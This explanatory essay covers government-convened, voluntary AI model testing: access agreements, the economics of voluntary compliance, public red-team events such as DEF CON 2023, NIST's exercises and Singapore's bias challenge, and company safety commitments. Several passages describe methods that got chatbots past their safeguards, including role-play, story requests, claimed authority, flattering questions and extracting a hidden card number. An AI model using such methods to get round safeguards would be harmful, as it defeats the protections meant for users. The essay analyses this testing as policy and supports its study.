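# Government as convener rather than regulator of AI model testing

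## What it means for a government to convene AI tests, and why companies agree

A government convenes AI tests when it brokers, hosts or runs tests that the models' developers can legally refuse to take part in. Most government testing of advanced AI since 2023 has taken this form. It ranges from public events where volunteers try to make chatbots misbehave to confidential tests of unreleased models. The tests mainly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Testers want to know, for instance, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

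Two government bodies appear throughout this history. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI, or the UK institute). Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, CAISI until autumn 2026, and CAISSI since then (the US centre). Both usually work through access agreements, which are negotiated documents under which a company lets a government institute test its models. Governments first obtained access to unreleased models in 2023 and 2024.

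The alternative to convening is statutory testing, meaning any testing, disclosure or audit required by law, with a penalty for refusal. The European Union, China and several US states have such laws, and the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a company may accept a government's invitation because it expects a law if it declines.

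### The chain of a test

Any product test has five steps. A tester gets access to the product, tests it and reports the findings to someone. Someone then decides whether to sell the product, change it or hold it back, and someone decides how much of the findings to publish.

In a pre-deployment test, held before a model's public release, access depends wholly on the company's consent, because the model is on the company's own servers and is not yet on sale. Sometimes that consent is not enough. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute before release, and had then reversed that decision.

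Government staff may run the test, but the company decides which version of the model they can access and for how long. A convener has more freedom over the report because its own staff write it. But the findings may draw on confidential material, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards a company can use when it gives outsiders access to a model.

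When a government convenes AI tests, the company still decides whether to release its model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Both sides usually have to agree to publication, and sometimes the government is reluctant. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had still not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

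A law can make one part of the testing process mandatory and leave the others voluntary. For example, it might require a company to publish its own test results without requiring it to give officials access to the model.

### Why a model is harder to reach than a car

American crash tests are a useful comparison, partly because they are less compulsory than one might expect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, runs the New Car Assessment Program, which gives new vehicles one to five stars based on one frontal crash test, two side crash tests and an assessment of how easily the vehicle rolls over. According to NHTSA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement*, the ratings give consumers information about protection beyond what federal law requires.

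The legal duties are therefore quite narrow. Federal law sets minimum safety requirements for cars and requires a label on each new vehicle at the point of sale, and the star ratings go on that label, as NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* notes. But carmakers don't have to earn a particular number of stars, and they may lawfully sell a one-star car. Under this programme, the agency has no more say over whether a product launches than an AI convener has.

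Its strength is that NHTSA can test cars without the manufacturer's consent and publish the results. Anyone can buy a finished car, so the agency can buy one and drive it into a barrier. It also chooses which vehicles to test, and prefers those with high expected sales, structural redesigns or improved safety equipment, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The vehicles on its list for model year 2024 represented about 86% of the new fleet. The agency publishes its test procedures and reports, according to its guide to the programme, and the star ratings give manufacturers a commercial reason to improve.

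Food inspectors can take a packet off a shelf and test it. Testers can do the same with an AI model only after release, when anyone can open an account and query it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, a tester can examine it without asking the maker. An ordinary account is much less useful for testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a public version can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Testing after release also means that users already have access to any dangerous ability. A state that wants to examine a model earlier must obtain the company's consent or compel access.

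### Kinds of access, and what each lets a tester learn

Agreeing to a test commits a company to little until the level of access is settled, because "access" can mean anything from a chat window to the model's own files. Researchers commonly distinguish between black-box access (the tester sees only inputs and outputs), grey-box access (the tester also sees some of the model's workings) and white-box access (the tester sees all of them). The table draws on Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

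| Access | What the tester receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use (black-box) | The ability to send prompts and read answers | Reveals the more obvious dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards |
| Safeguards reduced (still black-box) | A "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests; filters switched off; sometimes the model's written reasoning | Separates a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to |
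| Partial view inside (grey-box) | The probabilities behind each word; some internal signals; the ability to train the model further on chosen data | Gives better estimates of rare behaviour and of the most the model could do |
| Full view inside (white-box) | All internal signals and the means to alter them | Can uncover abilities or behaviour that questioning misses entirely |
| Internal documents | Details of training data, safeguards and the company's own test results | Lets the tester check the company's claims and look for its blind spots |

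If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing that answer. A tester who can read the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words can estimate the rate much more directly. White-box work does not require the files to leave the company's premises, since testers can work there or through a controlled interface.

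Specialists disagree on how to classify some kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model, a version without refusals, as black-box access because the tester still only sends prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places it "outside the box", together with source code, logs and training data. So when a company announces that it gave "black-box access", testers may or may not have received a helpful-only model.

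The documents that companies share with evaluators vary just as widely. OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That offers some reassurance, but much less than reading the results would.

Time also limits what testers can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that with three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to use tools they already have. But over a longer period, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

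Every step down the table puts a greater burden on the company. Its engineers have to support the testers, and testing may delay the release. The company may also lose secrets, since researchers have shown that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access is often limited to the black-box kind and still depends on the developer's discretion. A company therefore needs a reason to grant more than the minimum.

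### Agreement under the threat of a law

Economists studied much the same question in the 1990s, when governments began to sign voluntary agreements with polluters. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, and again in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), analysed the bargain between a regulator and a firm when a legislature may step in if they fail to agree. In simplified form, the firm accepts when

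C ≤ pS + B

A firm that agrees to take part in the tests bears a cost C and gains a benefit B. Refusing has a chance p of bringing a law that would cost the firm S, so the expected loss from refusing is pS. The firm will agree as long as its net cost of agreeing, C − B, is no more than pS.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's decision depends on p, the chance that refusal leads to a testing law. Suppose such a law would cost the company $50 million, p is 20%, and participation is worth $3 million in goodwill and free expertise. The company will then accept any arrangement that costs up to 0.2 × $50m + $3m = $13 million. If p drops to 2%, the ceiling falls to $4 million. The company would still agree to a week of ordinary queries that costs $2 million, but no longer to a $10 million month with safeguards off, a team of engineers on call and a delayed launch.

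Segerson and Miceli reached a similar result for pollution. They showed that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that suits both sides, but the amount of pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely legislation is. If the same logic holds for AI, a government with almost no threat of legislation behind it can still expect companies to sign agreements, but it should expect those agreements to require little of them.

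When nobody expects a law, only the term B remains. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, gives a fuller version of the condition, in which the benefits include higher sales, public goodwill, subsidies and lower expected payments for damages. She found that the prospect of higher sales gives producers little incentive when they sell credence goods, whose safety buyers cannot judge even after repeated use. Buyers cannot detect pesticide residues on fruit, for example. A frontier model looks similar. A subscriber cannot tell from daily use whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and the victims might be people who never bought the product.

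The simple condition also treats p as fixed, although both sides can try to change it. In the model in Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, the regulator can spend effort on getting a law passed, and the firm can voluntarily clean up a little beforehand. Early clean-up reduces what the regulator would gain from a law, so the regulator puts in less effort and p falls. The firm then faces a weaker threat when it negotiates. In their model, this leaves society worse off than if the firm had not cleaned up early, but the opposite holds where the regulator can legislate but cannot make agreements. An AI company's own published safety tests could have the same effect, whatever the company's motives.

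Political scientists call the background threat the "shadow of hierarchy". *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Heritier and Eckert, 2008) found that the threat of legislation had prompted the European industries it studied to regulate themselves on environmental matters. Once the industries had avoided legislation, the threat faded and there was little control over what they did. Even a credible threat does not always work. Niclas Meyer studied self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight between ships, trains and lorries. Those involved found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, but it did not have the effect that the theory predicts.

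### When one refusal changes little

A law would normally bind the whole industry, rather than one company as assumed so far, so each company weighs how much its own refusal changes the odds of a law. Suppose a law has an 18% chance if every company takes part and a 20% chance if one stays out. Staying out costs that company only 0.02 × $50m = $1 million in expected regulation. With B still at $3 million, its ceiling is $4 million, even though the law is about as likely as in the first example. Economists call it free-riding when a company benefits from the absence of a law while its rivals pay for the cooperation that prevents one.

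*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax that leaves each firm with $64 if the firms don't meet that target voluntarily. If both join a voluntary scheme, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it must cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 units and earns $100. Each firm would therefore prefer to stay out while the other joins. But if one stays out, the other is still better off joining and earning $84 than being taxed and earning $64. So one firm joins, the other does not, and the regulator meets its target of 16 units.

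That last part does not carry over to AI, because testing one company's model reveals nothing about the model of a rival that declined. One factory can cut pollution on another's behalf, so partial participation can be enough to meet a pollution target, but in AI testing it can leave a government ignorant of the model it most needs to see. On the other hand, only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a refusal by one of them is likely to move p more than a refusal by one small manufacturer among thousands.

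### What voluntary environmental programmes achieved

Voluntary pollution control programmes have a long and rather discouraging record. In Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work*, Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer summarise their edited volume of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. The effects ranged from zero to 28%, and were typically close to 5% for energy programmes. Stronger rewards and threats led many more firms to join but only slightly increased what each firm achieved.

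The high figure came from 33/50, a scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began in 1991 to halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels within four years. Releases fell by more than half, but some of the fall was due to laws already in force. One study that left out two chemicals covered by an international treaty found that participation had raised emissions. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* reports that Ruohao Zhang and Neha Khanna later examined records from 8,670 plants and found no large average difference between participants and others. Only the major polluters in the programme cut their emissions relative to non-participants, which the researchers attributed to public scrutiny. Some of the smaller polluters in the programme polluted more.

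Other research supports this. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides studied more than 30,000 firms and found that those outside voluntary programmes performed 7.7% better than those inside, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press report. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective*, pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that members' environmental performance depended on how rigorous the programme's internal rules were.

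Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash describe a more basic problem in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. The EPA credited its flagship program, Performance Track, with cuts in pollution, but it never collected data on trends among firms outside the program, so it could not show that members had done anything they would not have done anyway. The two researchers found that members differed from other firms most in their interest in community outreach.

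The percentages from these studies do not apply to AI tests, where a company agrees to give a tester access rather than to cut emissions. In both cases, though, it is unclear what companies would have done without the program. AI companies test their own models before release, so when a government finds a flaw, the company might have found it anyway.

### Leverage, information and accountability

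One question about any such arrangement is how much leverage the government has, meaning whatever makes a company agree to a test, or change a model or a release because of one. The threat of a law is one source of leverage, and a government may have others, such as expertise the company lacks. A signed agreement alone is weak evidence of leverage, since the company may have agreed only to what it already planned to do. A delayed launch or a repaired safeguard is better evidence, if someone can trace it to the test.

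Information is what the government and the public learn from a test that they would not otherwise know. The two can learn very different amounts. A government institute might spend weeks testing a helpful-only model and gain a detailed understanding of it, while the public reads a paragraph in the system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests and risks at release.

Accountability depends on whether someone outside the arrangement can see the promises and the findings, and can penalize failure. Voluntary schemes can provide a good deal of accountability. From 1996, Denmark rebated nearly all of a new green tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an energy-efficiency agreement. The firms had to complete verified energy audits and carry out every measure that would pay for itself within a set period. Signing was optional, but a firm that signed and didn't follow through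 had to repay the whole rebate.

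## Public red-team events, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from eight AI developers misbehave. The White House backed the event. In late 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the government of Singapore held smaller events, both in partnership with the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

### How the White House brought companies to DEF CON

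The idea came from hackers, and it nearly failed because no company would supply a model. Sven Cattell, a mathematician who founded AI Village, DEF CON's machine-learning group, began planning the event in 2022. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, he recalls that a few developers were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Users then posted thousands of examples of its misbehaviour without warning OpenAI first, and the developers' lawyers and communications staff expected the same from a room full of hackers. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

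Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, revived the plan. In March he and Cattell held a trial at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where community college students attacked an open model. Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023) reports that the workshop caught the attention of government officials. The White House science office liked how well the event fitted its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of five principles for protecting the public. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence that year, led the task design. Scale AI, a data company that already worked for most of the developers, built the testing platform.

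The White House's *Fact Sheet* of May 4, 2023, listed seven companies that had agreed to take part: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta joined later, and Microsoft took part without supplying a model. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported from the conference that convincing the companies had required the White House's involvement.

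The companies negotiated terms under which participants would not know which model they were attacking and the organisers would wait six months before disclosing the findings. Security researchers similarly give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". The reporter expected the final report to avoid comparing one company's model with another's.

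Under those conditions, a company risked little by attending, because a participant who made a chatbot fail could not say whose it was. Companies also chose what to submit. Some supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces in part. A fault found in Las Vegas might therefore not exist in the product the company sold. Companies that took part got free labour and a place on a White House list. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, said a company can't do red-teaming on that scale internally.

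### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Each participant had 50 minutes at a locked-down laptop and could attempt any of 21 tasks. One task was to extract a hidden credit card number from the model. Others were to make a model get a sum wrong, invent a landmark, misstate citizens' rights or treat one group of people worse than another. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had worked, and judges awarded points. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

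In Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers reported 2,244 participants and 164,208 messages. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42.3%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while the task on unequal treatment of minority and majority groups drew 191.

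Some answers were hard to judge. One participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions, and the judges could not agree whether this amounted to calling some people less valuable than others. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

The organisers had promised a report for February 2024, but it came out in early April, almost eight months after the event. The highest success rates were for bad arithmetic, at 76% of submitted attempts, and invented geography, at 61%, according to ITPro Today. False statements about the law succeeded 45% of the time. Participants found it much harder to make a chatbot break its rules than to make it say something untrue.

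Participants got their best results with methods that were hard to tell apart from ordinary use: asking for a story, giving the model a role to play, or claiming to be an authority on the subject. The report concluded that innocent users who mention personal details or preferences may push a model towards the answer they want to hear. It also found that models usually matched an aggressive user's hostility without adding to it, and occasionally calmed things down.

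The data did not identify the companies, so the report could describe chatbots only as a group and could not show customers which were safer. The authors included staff from two of the companies, Cohere and Google, and all the partners received the report in advance for review. The authors maintain that they worked independently.

In a statement quoted by Rappler, the White House had said that the exercise would let companies "take steps to fix issues found in those models". The report's summary suggests that developers could use the data as a benchmark, but it does not identify any model that was fixed. Cattell had borrowed much of his approach from a medical-device lab at DEF CON, where hackers report a flaw to the manufacturer at once and can publish it and take credit after the manufacturer has fixed it. The chatbot competition awarded points whether or not a flaw was fixed.

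AI Village came closer to the medical model a year later, without a White House partnership. At DEF CON in August 2024, 495 hackers examined OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. They had to show that the model's documentation misdescribed its purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel of the institute's safety staff ruled on changes to the documentation and paid cash for successful reports (*To Err is AI*, 2024). *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, called this second event "less flashy and more procedural". Its outcome was easier to trace, though the changes were to the documentation rather than the model.

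### NIST's two exercises and the missing report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with Humane Intelligence on a two-stage exercise in autumn 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages from the organisers' perspective.

The first was held online in September and October and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled attacked chatbots in three deliberately harmless settings. They tried to make a television guide reveal how series end, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel adviser invent facts. Each setting stood in for something more serious. A chatbot that gives away a plot twist, for example, might also give away personal or dangerous information. Using harmless stand-ins let NIST publish the testers' instructions without teaching anyone anything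 harmful. But a company may guard spoilers and dangerous information in quite different ways, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the wider pilot, which also included scripted tests and ordinary use, according to the abstract by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The full account, NIST (2025), appeared in November 2025, about 13 months after the testing. It gives example scores for three applications, identified by letter. Their red-teaming scores ran from 2.88 to 3.55 on a scale of 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. But each application performed a different task, and NIST warns readers not to compare them. Even spoilers were hard to judge consistently. In one set of judgements across the three settings, annotators found a broken safeguard 185 times and an intact one 445 times, and could not decide 111 times.

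The second stage took place in person on October 24–26, 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers drew the testers from the 30 best scorers online and split them into two teams. The teams tested office products from four companies that could, for example, answer questions about documents or generate video. This time companies had applied to take part, and the organisers chose among them. The teams looked for failures in six categories from NIST's guidance on generative AI and assessed whether that guidance was useful as a framework for red-teaming. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, one tester remembers meeting staff from NIST, the White House, the federal cybersecurity agency, Microsoft and Meta.

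The report on that work was finished but never published, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays a WIRED investigation. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED the findings were withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In July 2025 the new administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of red-teaming and also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework.

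NIST's November 2025 report covers the three online settings, including how chatbots handled television spoilers, but what the best testers found in office software at the more demanding Arlington stage has not been made public. Kennedy and colleagues name NIST as the partner for the online stage but attribute the Arlington stage to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", and their paper gives no count of the faults found there. The public also can't tell whether any of the four companies fixed anything. The companies had set the limits on disclosure in Las Vegas, but if WIRED's sources are right, the government set them after Arlington, and neither the testers nor the participating companies had an obvious way to make it publish.

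### Singapore's test of bias in nine countries

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry, wanted to know whether AI safeguards built mainly for Western users would work in Asia. In November 2024, it invited 54 experts in language, culture and society from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam to Singapore. Each national team tested in English and one regional language: Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. Another 308 people from seven countries joined online in December, when the organisers added Tamil.

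The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore built for South-East Asian languages. Each country received three models under codenames. The developers agreed to take part, but IMDA depended on their agreement less than the White House had, because every model except Claude was open-weight.

Before the event, the experts met online and chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants put caste first, for example, and Vietnamese participants named prejudice against the young. Testers had to behave like ordinary users instead of hackers, with at most three prompts per attempt. In the November sessions, they flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators who knew the languages upheld 1,335 of them (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025).

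| Type of bias | English: flagged | English: upheld | Regional languages: flagged | Regional languages: upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 218 | 47.2% | 352 | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 180 | 48.9% | 330 | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 207 | 55.6% | 298 | 63.8% |
| Wealth and class | 145 | 46.2% | 281 | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 79 | 44.3% | 119 | 77.3% |
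| All | 829 | 49.2% | 1,380 | 67.2% |

Flattering questions were effective at eliciting stereotypes. A model that might refuse to name the ugliest or poorest people in a country would often name the prettiest or richest. Requests for stories also elicited stereotypes. When a tester asked for a conversation between three convicts with different vices, the model gave the convicts names that matched local ethnic stereotypes.

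IMDA concluded that safeguards may be weaker outside English, and called its results "indicative signals". That caution is right, because the percentages show how often an annotator agreed with a tester who had already flagged an answer. Nobody counted the answers that raised no objection, so the percentages are not rates of bias. English and regional answers also had different annotators. The scoring partly explains why 86.1% of the upheld cases needed only one prompt, since testers got three points for using a single prompt and one point for using three. Some testers forced a model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects that the model may simply have picked whichever came first, which testers could have checked by reversing the order.

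More than 1,300 upheld examples are enough to establish that ordinary questions in these languages can produce stereotyped answers, whatever the exact percentages. In 2026 IMDA ran a second challenge, on leaks of private data from AI applications, and its officials again reported weaker protection in regional languages, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*.

Singapore also published much faster than the Americans. Its report came out on February 11, 2025, less than two months after the online sessions ended. According to a Straits Times article carried by Magzter, the aim was to urge developers to fix their models. The report contains general advice for developers, such as hiring people with the right linguistic skills, but doesn't describe any fixes to the four models. It also doesn't rank them, because testers had asked each model different questions. Leaving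 out a ranking may make it easier for a government to publish quickly.

### Evidence or publicity

Critics worry that such events are mostly for show. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes a fear that red-teaming is "security theater", and observes that it reassures the public, governments and investors about the safety of AI. The timing in 2023 gave that fear some basis, because companies promised the White House in July to red-team their models and a month later could point to a public event where many people were doing so.

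The figures from DEF CON also support the complaint that short sessions find shallow faults. Participants exchanged an average of about 73 messages with the models, roughly half of them the models' replies, which left little room to develop an attack, abandon it and try another. Developers could have discovered that chatbots in 2023 were bad at arithmetic without 2,244 participants. None of the 21 tasks tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a real network. Those risks became the main concern of the government institutes founded soon afterwards.

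But the shallowness came more from the format than from the volunteers, since members of the public found many faults when they had more time and the chance to win prize money. In March and April 2025, the UK institute and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long public competition that paid $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to induce 44 kinds of harmful behaviour in AI agents, which carry out tasks with software as well as answering questions. They made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or roughly 3.4% of the time, according to Gray Swan (2025).

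Later competitions also produced findings that the DEF CON terms had ruled out. NIST, describing the analysis of one such contest, reported that frontier models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models were not uniformly safer. Some families of attack worked across several models, which suggests that those models share a weakness. Buyers and regulators can use such findings, but researchers can't produce them from data with the companies' labels removed.

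The organisers defend public events mainly for their breadth. Kennedy and colleagues argue that company teams are too uniform and tend to look for the harms that the company itself has listed. Some examples from DEF CON support this argument. A German-speaking doctoral student found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English. A visitor from Oklahoma asked about an early politician from his state and received a flattering portrait that omitted the man's part in racist laws. Finding these faults required knowledge of the language or the history but no technical skill. Singapore based its whole design on using that kind of knowledge, and so has better evidence for breadth.

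Neither event established how much the volunteers added, because the published results don't compare their findings with the companies' own tests. The EPA's Performance Track had the same gap.

Organisers also want the public to understand AI better, and even a shallow fault can serve that purpose. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation partly as a way to make people aware of how these systems fail. The 220 community college students and others the organisers brought to Las Vegas saw for themselves that a confident answer can be false. This is a real benefit, but a government could provide it using models already on sale, without an agreement with anyone. In Foreign Policy's *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), Humane Intelligence's researchers said that the exercise was no substitute for other safeguards and that it had covered only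 text, at a time when companies were already building systems for images, audio and video.

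## Written promises to test, 2023 to 2025, and how far they were kept

A public red-team event lasts a few days and covers only the models that companies bring. To get new models tested routinely, governments asked companies for written promises. They collected three sets: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies faced no penalty for breaking any of them.

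### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight commitments. Under the first, the companies agreed to red-team every major release within scope, using both their own staff and outsiders, including "independent domain experts". They agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. Under the sixth, they agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

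The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023 did not specify how many experts would test a model, for how long, or with what kind of access. They gave no government the right to test anything and set no deadline for the companies' reports. They also covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so, read literally, they exempted a model that matched the best on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the change in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most detailed study of how far companies kept these promises.

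The Bletchley statement, which covered testing by governments, was worded even more loosely. On November 2, 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met representatives of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its DeepMind division, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the meeting, all of them "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in seeing that outside tests take place before and after release. But no company promised in the statement to hand over an unreleased model.

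In its press release, the UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their models. Some reporters understood the companies to have promised more. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and that three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to Politico. If the companies did agree to that, the published statement did not include it, so the public had no text to hold them to.

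The Seoul promises were more specific. On May 21, 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework, its own policy on severe risks, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework defines thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explains what the company will do if a model reaches one. The companies promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

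The companies promised less about outside testing. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, commits them to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments (the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters). Britain had co-hosted the summit and had the most developed plans for testing, but none of the 16 companies had its headquarters there. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help to assess their models, so a company could comply by explaining that no government took part.

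| | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 9, counting Google and DeepMind as one | 16, later 20 |
| Outside testing | Outside red-teaming of major releases within scope | Governments to help see that outside tests take place | Companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Deadline for companies | None | None | February 2025 for the framework, none for tests |
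| What companies would publish | A report on each significant new model within scope | Nothing specified | A safety framework, and an account of how outsiders take part |

### How companies scored on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three cover the red-teaming commitment: whether the company red-teams internally, whether it uses outsiders, and whether the work covers all the listed risks. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, for evidence. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements, 30 for each of 16 companies, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

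The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Red-teaming was one of the weaker areas, with an average score of 35%. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of outside red-teaming, while six had published evidence of neither. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered every kind of risk on the list. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with a government, because they had signed agreements with the US centre. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations.

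Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The paper gives the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The figures differ because Palantir is listed among 11 companies that scored zero but has 100% in the table of scores. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%). They did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images (92%), partly because companies that make no such content got the points automatically.

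These scores measure what companies publish, which can differ a good deal from what they do. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. Only the sixth commitment required any public reporting on models, so a company might protect its weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero without having broken its promise. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

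It is also hard to tell whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better suited the first group's business practices. Some of the later signatories largely do not develop models, so promises about unreleased models made little sense for them. The researchers recommend that companies report publicly, about six months after making such promises, what they did differently as a result.

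### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main Seoul promise was easier to check because companies had to produce a written framework by a set date. The text did not assign anyone to check it, and non-profits did most of the work of counting which companies had complied. The frameworks were due at the Paris summit, where speakers emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

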